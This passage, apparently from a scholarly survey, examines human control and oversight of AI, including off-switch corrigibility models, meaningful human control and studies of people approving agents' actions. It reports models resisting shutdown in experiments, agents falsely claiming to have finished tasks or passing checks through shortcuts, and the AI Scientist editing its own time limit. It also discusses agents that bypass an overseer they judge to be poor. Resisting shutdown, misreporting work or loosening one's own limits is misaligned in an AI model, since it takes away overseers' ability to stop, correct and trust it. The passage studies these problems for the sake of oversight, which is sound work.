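This incentive weakens as the human's judgement gets worse or the robot becomes more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. A robot can bypass an adult for the same reason. If the overseer stops 80% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, and the robot believes that only one action in a thousand is bad, it expects a value of about 0.945 from waiting for her and about 0.979 from acting at once, so it bypasses her. If its belief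 is correct, this is good for her on average. If the belief is wrong, she loses the switch when she most needs it. Carey and Everitt similarly object that agents designed in this way may ignore instructions when the human is less rational or when the agents' initial beliefs are inaccurate.

The off-switch game and shutdown instructability differ on whether an AI should obey a poor overseer. In the off-switch game, the robot defers only while it expects deferring to help. Shutdown instructability requires obedience whatever the overseer is like, and separately requires that the overseer judge well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli and colleagues that when the human is not perfectly rational, an agent with a good model of the human's preferences can achieve more by departing from literal instructions. This favours selective obedience, but people usually want an off switch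 in case the agent's model is not good, so unconditional obedience seems better for the switch itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation. A rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one, but giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to defer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, attributes this reduced willingness to the information conveyed by the AI's choice to wait.

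Nayebi's design makes deference the system's highest priority, ahead of keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. The priorities are spaced far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh deference, so in the single-round model the system waits even for an irrational human. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can have negative expected utility and that a beneficial system can be incorrigible, so corrigibility does not by itself guarantee a benefit. To show that people benefit from the design, Nayebi must also assume vigilance and caution.

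In some experiments, AI models have avoided being shut down. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that the researchers had originally told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to let a shutdown interrupt it. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

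As Thorstad argues, a 2% rate of shutdown resistance is weak evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown in an emergency. However, obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense requires a system to comply with probability 1, so even a 2% rate of resistance violates it. As with Yue's email agent, a switch is safer if it does not rely on the model's cooperation.

### What the model leaves out

Carey and Everitt's model allows only two instructions, stop or carry on. They defend this simplification by arguing that each moment of a longer interaction can be treated as a separate shutdown decision, and that a system is unlikely to resist further correction once it has shut down. But engineers often want to redirect an agent or narrow its permissions, and the proof does not cover those instructions. It is also not always clear what shutting down means. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity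 network could be dangerous, so a proper shutdown would have to hand control back to people in an orderly way.

A more serious limit is that the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises performance subject to their three conditions, but applying it directly would require knowing this function. They acknowledge that anyone who knew it could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need to give instructions. The definitions are more useful as a standard for judging imperfect methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer, or using tools that inspect a model's internal workings for signs of lying.

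The utility in the proof is also that of the human in the model. If that person uses an agent to commit fraud, all three conditions can hold while the victims lose their savings. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit what users can make a system do. They suggest that it may be better for the system to answer to some democratic process, but note that such a process can make inappropriate requests too.

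## The view that control is responsiveness to human reasons

The careful engineer and the tired one have equal causal power over the coding agent, but only the careful engineer's answers depend on what the commands would do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this kind of dependence central to control. They say a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour varies with the human moral reasons and facts that matter in the situation, and can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

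They give two reasons why a working button is not enough. A person in the loop may lack influence or information where it matters most. Even a person whose deliberate action makes a real difference may be in no state to respond properly, or may misjudge what the machine can do. The engineer who lets the agent delete the customer records because she thinks the folder is junk intends to delete a folder and is able to, but she doesn't understand why she shouldn't.

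### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to the philosophy of free will to find what control requires beyond causal power. They side with compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought people were responsible for an action if it came from their own desires and not from outside force. Present-day compatibilists find this too weak, because the actions of someone with a serious mental disorder also come from that person's desires. The view that control is causal power is much like the older position.

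They take a stronger standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control, the kind of control that Fischer's driver has over a right turn despite the hidden defect in the steering. The full theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), a process responds to reasons if it leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some.

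Suppose a person with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk. They know they ought to help, but fear keeps them indoors. Their mind has causal control over their staying in, since their own fear produces it, but they lack rational control because good reasons to go out don't change what they do. A powerful drug can also prevent a person's reasons from affecting their actions.

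Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process is a person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it. The person must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and must have good evidence for believing this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing, by contrast, may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's.

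Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes within one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. An engineer's decision passes through her memory and habits, and it can also pass through a coding agent, an approval prompt and a backup system. Applied to this larger system, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

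### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Imagine a television viewer watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While the viewer is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is the champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but most people would not call it knowledge. Nozick's explanation is that knowing something takes more than a true belief. Two conditionals must also hold:

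- if it were false, the person would not believe it;
- if it were true, the person would believe it, even had circumstances been a little different.

The viewer fails the condition about falsehood, because they would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost.

An image classifier can go wrong in much the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the classifier had learned to rely on the snow and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses the same fault in medical imaging, where a network may label scans as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image. Such shortcuts are hard to anticipate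 because people often cannot interpret the features a network relies on. A good record therefore proves little unless it includes cases where the shortcut would give the wrong answer, such as huskies in snow. Similarly, even a thousand harmless deletions would not show that a coding agent can recognise a valuable file unless it had also encountered valuable files.

Control requires two kinds of tracking. The beliefs that people form by using the system must follow the facts, and the system's behaviour must follow the reasons that those facts provide. Suppose commanders would call off an attack if there were children at the target. They need a system that would detect the children and then hold fire. The system doesn't have to be infallible, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic machine learning systems if they are reliable enough for the purpose. Ratti, who adapts the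 two conditions to science, goes further and treats control as a matter of degree. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how reliable the system must be, and across which situations. Himmelreich leaves a similar decision open in his rival account, which refers to "relevantly similar" situations.

Designers can improve tracking by changing a machine's environment instead of the machine itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road with separate lanes for automated vehicles. Similarly, a coding agent that can't tell valuable files from junk could work on a disposable copy of them.

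### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car at the time. Most people still hold the driver responsible, because that inability resulted from a decision to drink before driving. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person is responsible instead. Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility tracing, and usually apply it to one person's earlier and later actions.

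Complex machines involve many people. Aircraft carry systems that steer them away from each other, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. If a pilot finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a collision, the pilot may be responsible for not checking it earlier. But pilots rely on designers, inspectors and mechanics, so if the pilot did nothing wrong, responsibility may lie with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such systems reasonably easy to check.

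Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

To show why one person needs both kinds of understanding, they describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to deploy it. The commanders accept that this is their job, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The organisation has all the necessary understanding, but nobody in it both knows when to hold the weapon back and accepts responsibility for that decision. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse.

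Naming a responsible commander in the rules does not close the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it could obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could deactivate it at once. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure tells them to. They therefore want training as well as liability rules, because their condition for human control is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only that there is someone to blame.

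### Control with nobody in the loop

This account differs from the driver model because tracking and tracing can both hold with nobody at the controls, and can both fail even when somebody is there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time. In 2018, however, they thought that the robotic weapons of the day would fail the tracking condition if left to start attacks by themselves in an unpredictable environment.

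Take the engineer who approves each command. For deletions to track the reasons that matter, two things must be true of her and the agent together:

- if a folder held only temporary files, they would delete it;
- if it held the only copy of something valuable, they would not.

When she approves the deletion of the customer records without looking, the second conditional is false. Tracing may fail too, for example, if the agent's developers know that it doesn't check for backups and expect users to catch its mistakes, while she accepts responsibility for the result but assumes that the agent does check. The system is not under meaningful human control, even though she is in the loop and the prompt works perfectly.

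Now suppose the agent runs overnight without asking anyone for approval. Before going home, the engineer set up the file system to refuse to delete any file that has no backup. She tested this on dummy folders with and without backups, she knows which mistakes it won't catch, and she accepts that she must answer for them. Both conditionals are now true, so on this account she controls the deletions while she is asleep. On the causal view she also has control, of the anticipatory kind, because she set the limits, but she would have just as much if she had chosen them at random.

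Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the tracking condition to agents of this sort. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a decent reason for declining each meeting it turns down, such as a clash or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whom the head of the group is committed to supervising. The agent has responded to proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, but missed a distal one, a commitment that shows up only across many actions. An attentive person approving each refusal could easily have missed it too, so having a human in the loop would not have secured control here.

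They propose that the head of the group write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then reviews its behaviour for patterns and revises the document. In doing so, she may well discover commitments she had never thought to write down. If harm results, she must explain and justify her instructions even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

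All this assumes that an agent can act on such a document. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models did well on neatly packaged ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features from noisy material, a tracking failure much like the husky in the snow. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which undermines the review. They answer that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until it can meet the standard.

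### Which reasons count

The phrase "human reasons" is ambiguous. Veluwenkamp gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. This belief and desire are her motivating reason, the one she acts on. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, so if the day will be dry, Alida has no normative reason to take the umbrella. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility behind it does. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, the craving, but cannot respond to the fact that stopping would lead to a better life.

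Tracking also requires people's beliefs to follow the facts, which removes part of this problem. An engineer who wrongly thinks a folder is junk fails that requirement whichever kind of reason counts. The ambiguity matters more for people who know the facts but have bad aims.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, because of the military advantage. They hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control, since it responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly culpable. On their view, such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Their verdict about the weapon seems right, because it would be strange to tell a war crimes court that the commander had lost control. But it is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's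 reading. If tracking means tracking normative reasons, the weapon is out of control, because the facts count against the attack and the weapon does not respond to them. A defender of the account must either count motivating reasons and accept that control is compatible with atrocity, or count only normative reasons, in which case "control" starts to mean good behaviour and reveals less about who is in charge.

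Another problem for the normative reading is that a machine could satisfy tracking while ignoring every order, provided it always did what people had most reason to want. It could also satisfy tracing if its designer understood it and accepted responsibility. Its users could not stop it, as with the chatbot that Carey and Everitt describe as beneficial but not under the user's control. One reply is that people have good reason to want machines to obey them, so this machine fails to respond to at least one reason that matters. That reply works only if the account again includes the power to give effective orders.

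Veluwenkamp also questions whether tracking can identify who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If preventing deaths is a reason for a car's operator, it is equally a reason for its designer, so finding that the car responds to this reason would not show which of them controls it. Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which rules out several popular moral theories. They can require the system to track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they lose the support of the theory of responsibility. Or they can use only the tracing condition to assign responsibility, which he finds most plausible. This would change the account little, since tracing already mostly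 determines who is responsible in the examples of the pilot and the programmers.

Baum and colleagues try to defend the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. The duty to supervise these students belongs to the head of the group because she is their supervisor, even if everyone has reason to want students to do well. An agent that protects the students' meetings is therefore tracking her reasons. They accept that this answer covers only cases where someone has such a role.

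### When reasons do not settle the answer

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons count, the reasons might not favour one action. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A system that must respond to reasons can't use them to choose in a case like this.

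Kozlovski examines a proposal to rank reasons, so that a self-driving car obeys its driver's immediate wishes unless they conflict with a more distal reason. If the driver takes the wheel and fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control, because the driver also wants to get home safely. The ranking is clear here, but reasons are harder to rank in other cases. Kozlovski's example is an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, who could negotiate or punish and must weigh deterrence against reconciliation and justice against speed. A program could assign a number to each consideration and add them up, but Kozlovski thinks the numbers would be more precise than the reasons themselves.

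The difficulty also affects tracing when someone has to justify a machine's choice. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, when the reasons would have allowed either. If the system's explanation is A's age, a doctor who repeats it has not shown why A should come first, because other factors favoured B.

Kozlovski mentions two general strategies for such choices. One is to pick a more precise version of the vague standard and apply it, as a hospital might by publishing a rule for close cases. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can commit to an option and so give themselves a new reason for it. Kozlovski leaves open whether either would work for AI. A published rule at least seems feasible, and the people who wrote it could answer for it. Commitment looks more like something a person has to do, which would be an argument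 for handing these cases to a human. If such cases are common, though, a system that hands them all over may not be much use.

Kozlovski's objection shows that tracking is an incomplete account of control. Where the reasons permit several actions, it also matters who has the power to choose among them. The objection does not show that machines are uncontrollable, because human decision-makers face the same gaps in their reasons.

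### From philosophy to engineering

Engineers need a more concrete specification than "responsiveness to relevant moral reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates tracking and tracing into four properties. One of its examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The system learned from recordings of current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores.

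- **A moral operational design domain.** Designers should specify the situations in which the system may operate and what it ought to do there, as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it. In hiring, the domain might include reducing discrimination and letting candidates decide how to present themselves.
- **Compatible representations.** People and machines need matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. If the employer and the software mean different things by "teamwork", a high score for it misleads.
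- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Nobody should carry more responsibility than their authority allows, or have more authority than they are able to use. A manager who signs off the system's recommendations without assessing the candidates has authority but not the ability to use it well.
- **Links between human and machine actions.** People who make morally significant decisions about the system should know that they are responsible for them, and anyone investigating an outcome should be able to find the human decisions behind it.

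On the causal view, this employer has considerable control, because moving the pass mark changes who gets through. The four properties make it easier to say what is wrong, but they do not give a simple pass or fail. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the boundaries of the moral domain will remain unclear, because morally relevant features are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. They also acknowledge that requiring explicit links may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

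*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tries to measure the four properties. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car that set its own speed and helped to steer. In every automated run, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit them unless the driver intervened. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the automation stopped applying force when the driver pushed hard enough. After each run, drivers rated statements based on the properties, such as whether they had enough control and felt responsible. The more the two steering forces conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions.

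The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, so the researchers treat the result as a trial of their method. The ratings also measure whether drivers feel that a car tracks their reasons, not whether it does. A driver who has not noticed the motorcyclist may feel understood by a car that is heading straight for the motorcyclist, and a driver who struggles with the car over the steering may be saving someone's life. A more direct test would vary the facts and see whether the outcome changes, as the engineer did with her dummy folders.

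### Whether more control is always better

A car that obeyed every spoken order would give its passenger more causal power but make everyone less safe, because it would stop abruptly on a motorway if told to. This example challenges the assumption, made in most of this debate, that control over AI is a good thing. The responsiveness account handles it well, since a car that pulled over first would better track the reasons of the passenger and of other drivers.

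People often value self-control for its own sake and think it wrong in itself to control another person. Controlling an AI system may count as self-control if the system is an extension of its user's own agency. But some philosophers worry that if a robot were a person, or even just looked and behaved like one, wanting complete control over it could resemble wanting to dominate a human being. Giving up control might also be dangerous, so the makers of such robots would face a dilemma, which they could avoid by giving robots a human form only when they have a strong reason.

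Others reply that nobody needs complete control, and that considerable control over people is often unobjectionable. An employer may check an employee's work but should not interfere with the employee's religion. The purpose of the role both justifies and limits the employer's control. It remains an open question whether control over a humanlike robot would resemble an employer's authority or a jealous partner's interference.

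## The view that control needs knowledge, self-control and the right intentions

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce it. Usually, people can reliably avert a risk only if some action open to them would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues count an overseer as effective if and only if the overseer meets all four conditions.

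Oversight with a different purpose could have different requirements. *Don't blame me* suggests that overseers' limited knowledge and influence may matter less when a company uses them mainly to improve performance. Sterz and colleagues accept that other starting points are possible, but see no conflict between their account and aims such as accuracy or accountability.

### The four conditions

An overseer who is alert, well informed and determined to help, but presses a stop button that does not work, lacks only causal power.

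Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one makes a decision. The engineer who lets the coding agent delete the customer records may lack only this. She could be rested, read every prompt and want to protect the company's data, yet still approve the deletion because the folder's nondescript name doesn't show what is inside.

Overseers have self-control if they can choose any of the actions open to them and follow through. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull that an ordinary person cannot keep their mind on it. Drugs, a seizure or lack of sleep can have the same effect. An overseer whose mind has wandered also fails to notice what the vehicles are doing, and so soon loses epistemic access too. Only self-control is missing if an overseer sees a vehicle heading for a pedestrian, knows which button stops it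 and wants to press it, but freezes. An overseer can act fast and still have self-control. If the overseer of a factory robot slams the stop button milliseconds before the robot injures a worker, Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision.

Overseers have fitting intentions when their aims suit the role, which means reducing risks while giving suitable weight to other things, such as the interests of the system's users. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might understand it perfectly and still use the override to push down people of colour whom the system had ranked highly. A milder failure can occur when a human resources manager has to watch a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the unfairness uncorrected. Accountability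 can also backfire, because overseers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can explain their objection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* concedes that designers cannot keep ill-intentioned people out of the job, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

### Responsibility plus fitting intentions

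Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible. On their definition, people are responsible for something if they have the power to affect it, know enough about the situation and are in charge of their own actions. This gives a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

The second term is needed because responsible people can do great harm. The racist overseer is fully responsible for the applicants he pushes down but useless as a safeguard against unfairness. The formula also applies to the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for an unlawful attack. He meets all the conditions for responsibility and lacks only fitting intentions, so one can say that he had control without approving of how he used it.

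This suggests that the fourth condition, having the right intentions, isn't part of control. A getaway driver has bad intentions but still controls the car. Sterz and colleagues are defining effective oversight, and although they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, they never claim that someone with bad intentions lacks control. It seems clearest to say that someone who meets the first three conditions has control, and that the fourth concerns whether they will use it to do the job.

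The definition is less convincing about ignorance. When the engineer approved the deletion, she did not know what was in the folder, so by this definition she was not responsible for the loss of the records. If she had been too lazy to look, that verdict is too lenient. A defender can apply the definition to an earlier choice, as people do with a drunk driver. The engineer knew she hadn't opened the folder and she could have opened it, so she was responsible for not looking.

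This reply works only if the person made an earlier choice whose importance they could see, and people make few such choices when an agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Baum and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, argue that delegating to such an agent means giving up control and foresight of its individual actions. So under a theory that requires both, nobody is ever responsible for those actions. In one example, they hold the head of a research group answerable when the group's AI secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, since she could have taken precautions. She can reply that her instructions were adequate, or admit that they were faulty and offer an excuse, and she is open to blame only if she can do neither. This is compatible with the formula if being answerable requires less than being responsible, but then the formula covers only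 part of what people want to know when they ask who was responsible.

### Whether the four conditions are enough

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, or which intentions are fitting. Requirements differ between a factory robot and an admissions tool, and they regard effectiveness as a matter of degree. But without fixed thresholds, it is hard to tell whether meeting the four conditions guarantees success. In their account, overseers know enough if they know enough to achieve their objectives. On this reading, the conditions do guarantee success, but only because "enough" means enough to succeed, and an employer could not check beforehand whether a new overseer met them. If the employer instead sets a fixed standard, such as passing a course on the system's known faults, an overseer can meet it and still miss a fault that the course did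 not cover.

Raising the standard would not entirely solve this. The first three conditions describe what people are able to do and the fourth describes what they intend, but people sometimes fail to do things they are able and intend to do. The engineer may be able to read each command, and mean to, but click through one while distracted. If this counts as a loss of self-control, then having self-control means paying attention every time, and again nobody can check that until afterwards.

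Some of the same researchers have since loosened their position. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where a working group including Sterz and three of her co-authors discussed the definition. The group described the four conditions as key factors in effectiveness, alongside technical design and the organisation around the overseer, and held that oversight is effective only when it sufficiently reduces the risks. Lawyers at the seminar noted that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of the seminar, also judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

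The four conditions seem better used to find out why overseers miss errors, once an employer has measured how many they catch. They can also help explain the escalator accident near Boston, where the stop button worked but no rider pressed it. A few riders were willing to help, so they most likely did not notice the button, did not realise that stopping the escalator would help, or froze. Painting the button a brighter colour would address only the first of these problems.

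### What an overseer has to know

Epistemic access covers several kinds of knowledge, and an overseer can have some without the others. For the engineer and her coding agent, the main ones are:

- **The system's state.** She needs to know what the agent has already done and what it is trying to achieve with this command.
- **Its likely errors.** If she knows that the agent does not check for backups, she will look harder at deletions than at other commands.
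- **The available interventions.** Besides refusing, she may be able to edit the command, pause the agent or restore files afterwards.
- **The effects of intervening.** Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could be worse than letting it finish. Refusing may also achieve less than she expects, because agents typically look for another way to proceed after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out in its study of how software practitioners handle permission requests.

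The overseer must also judge which effects are preferable. Sterz and colleagues note that this can require knowledge of social or cultural norms as well as of the machine. In their view, she can still be ignorant of a great deal, just as most drivers control their cars without knowing how fuel injection works.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that monitoring can fail at three stages. The relevant information may be unavailable, or the overseer may fail to notice it or may misinterpret it. Each failure needs a different fix. If the prompt doesn't show which files a command will delete, training the engineer to read prompts more carefully won't help much. If the prompt lists the files but the list fills forty lines, a better layout might help. Misinterpretation can be harder to fix. A judge who sees that a system rates a defendant as high risk may then pay more attention to the evidence that fits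 the rating. As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss having people make up their own minds before they see the system's output.

They also find a gap in Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, which lists what overseers should be able to do. The list includes interpreting a system's output but does not mention its input. Someone overseeing a hiring system that scores video interviews might understand the scores well. But without knowing that the system uses tone of voice, they would have no reason to doubt a low score for a candidate with a sore throat.

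### Twelve seconds per command

The engineer has full causal power over each command if she has granted no standing permissions. But she has poor knowledge of what the commands will do, partly because of how the prompts are designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts show the command instead of its effects on files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine even though approving it lets any code in the script run.

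She also has little time. Anthropic reports that permission prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day. Suppose she receives 300 and can spare an hour for them:

3,600 seconds ÷ 300 commands = 12 seconds per command.

That is long enough to read a line of text, but too short to open a script and work out what it does. If one command in twenty needs two minutes, those fifteen commands take half the hour and leave about six seconds for each of the other 285. She would also have to recognise within six seconds which commands need two minutes. The prompts stay open until she answers, so she could take longer, but spending a minute on each would take five hours.

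Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting in advance which outputs a person reviews. If a filter sent the engineer only the twenty commands it rated riskiest, she would have three minutes for each. Whether that improved her oversight would depend on how accurate the ratings were.

Her self-control may also weaken with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval rates for changes written by humans fell over the same period in the same projects. The reviewers could still reject a change, so they kept their causal power. The study rules out one explanation other than weaker self-control, that the agents' changes got smaller and so easier to review.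 But the size of a change is not a reliable measure of its quality, and some reviewers may have learned, correctly, which changes they could trust.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. It's difficult to tell whether such people lack self-control or fitting intentions. Someone who tries to read the three-hundredth prompt but can't concentrate lacks self-control, and fewer prompts would probably help. Fewer prompts may not help if the person has a conflict of intentions and has decided that the deadline matters more than the review. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in people who grow careless after a long period without mishaps.

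An employer also can't assume that a careful person is careful about everything. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal what the agent did along the way, such as reading a file of passwords.

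Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. This is a reason not to treat general awareness of risk as epistemic access, but the survey does not show that awareness makes people careless. Heavy users, for example, might both hear about more incidents and have more prompts to deal with. The survey also relied on self-reported habits, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample.

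More than half of the responses to a question about what would make developers grant agents more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Observability directly improves an overseer's access to knowledge about the agent, while bounds and reversibility reduce how much the overseer needs to know. If the engineer can restore any deleted folder within a minute, she can reasonably approve a deletion without being sure what the folder contains.

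### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, proposes a different set of four components. Overseers need adequate knowledge of what an agent can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Knowledge and observation make up epistemic access. Separating them is useful because someone can know an agent's typical mistakes without seeing what it is doing today, or watch every step without knowing which ones matter. Control and intervention are forms of causal power. Control includes limiting an agent's tools and data, and intervention includes pausing the agent or undoing its work.

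This list doesn't include self-control or intentions, though Passi and Singh ask organisations to give overseers time, training and authority. They find that companies that build agents tend to support intervention and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

Their evidence comes partly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The setting suits this question well because the testers know the science and are looking for mistakes, so poor motivation is unlikely to be the cause when they have trouble overseeing an agent.

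One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light that turned on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved in each condition by averaging the speeds for each fly and then averaging across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so it passed. When the researchers audited the run, they found that the agent had used only one fly to represent the group, and this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Checking the output alone would not have revealed this, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with other flies.

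Auditing at this level takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. An overseer who read it all might still not learn why the agents chose a particular tool or changed strategy.

The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a simple graph to monitor the agent while it worked. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. If the lines didn't do this, Ryo could see at a glance that something had already gone wrong. The graph gave Ryo epistemic access with little effort, because it turned a long table of coordinates into something that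 a person who knows flies can judge.

The graph does not reveal every error. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, so an overseer would need to know about this kind of error to look for it. The team also examined the agents' work after each run rather than watching them continuously. The example therefore shows which signals could help someone monitor an agent, but gives little evidence about how well people do this while an agent is running.

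People steer the agent before it starts, by setting its limits and instructions. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the method to the agent. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt would amount to cheating, since the agent would be assembling a solution the scientists had already worked out. That problem arises when people test an agent, but ordinary users have a related one, because the more they have to anticipate and write down, the less work they save by delegating.

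Limits also need to hold once the agent is running. Passi and Singh recount a test of the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When the system's experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Its users knew what they wanted and had said so in advance, but they put the limit in code that the system could change.

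The fieldwork examples come from a single laboratory and don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. But they show that people with expertise and good intentions can still lack epistemic access, even to work they designed themselves.

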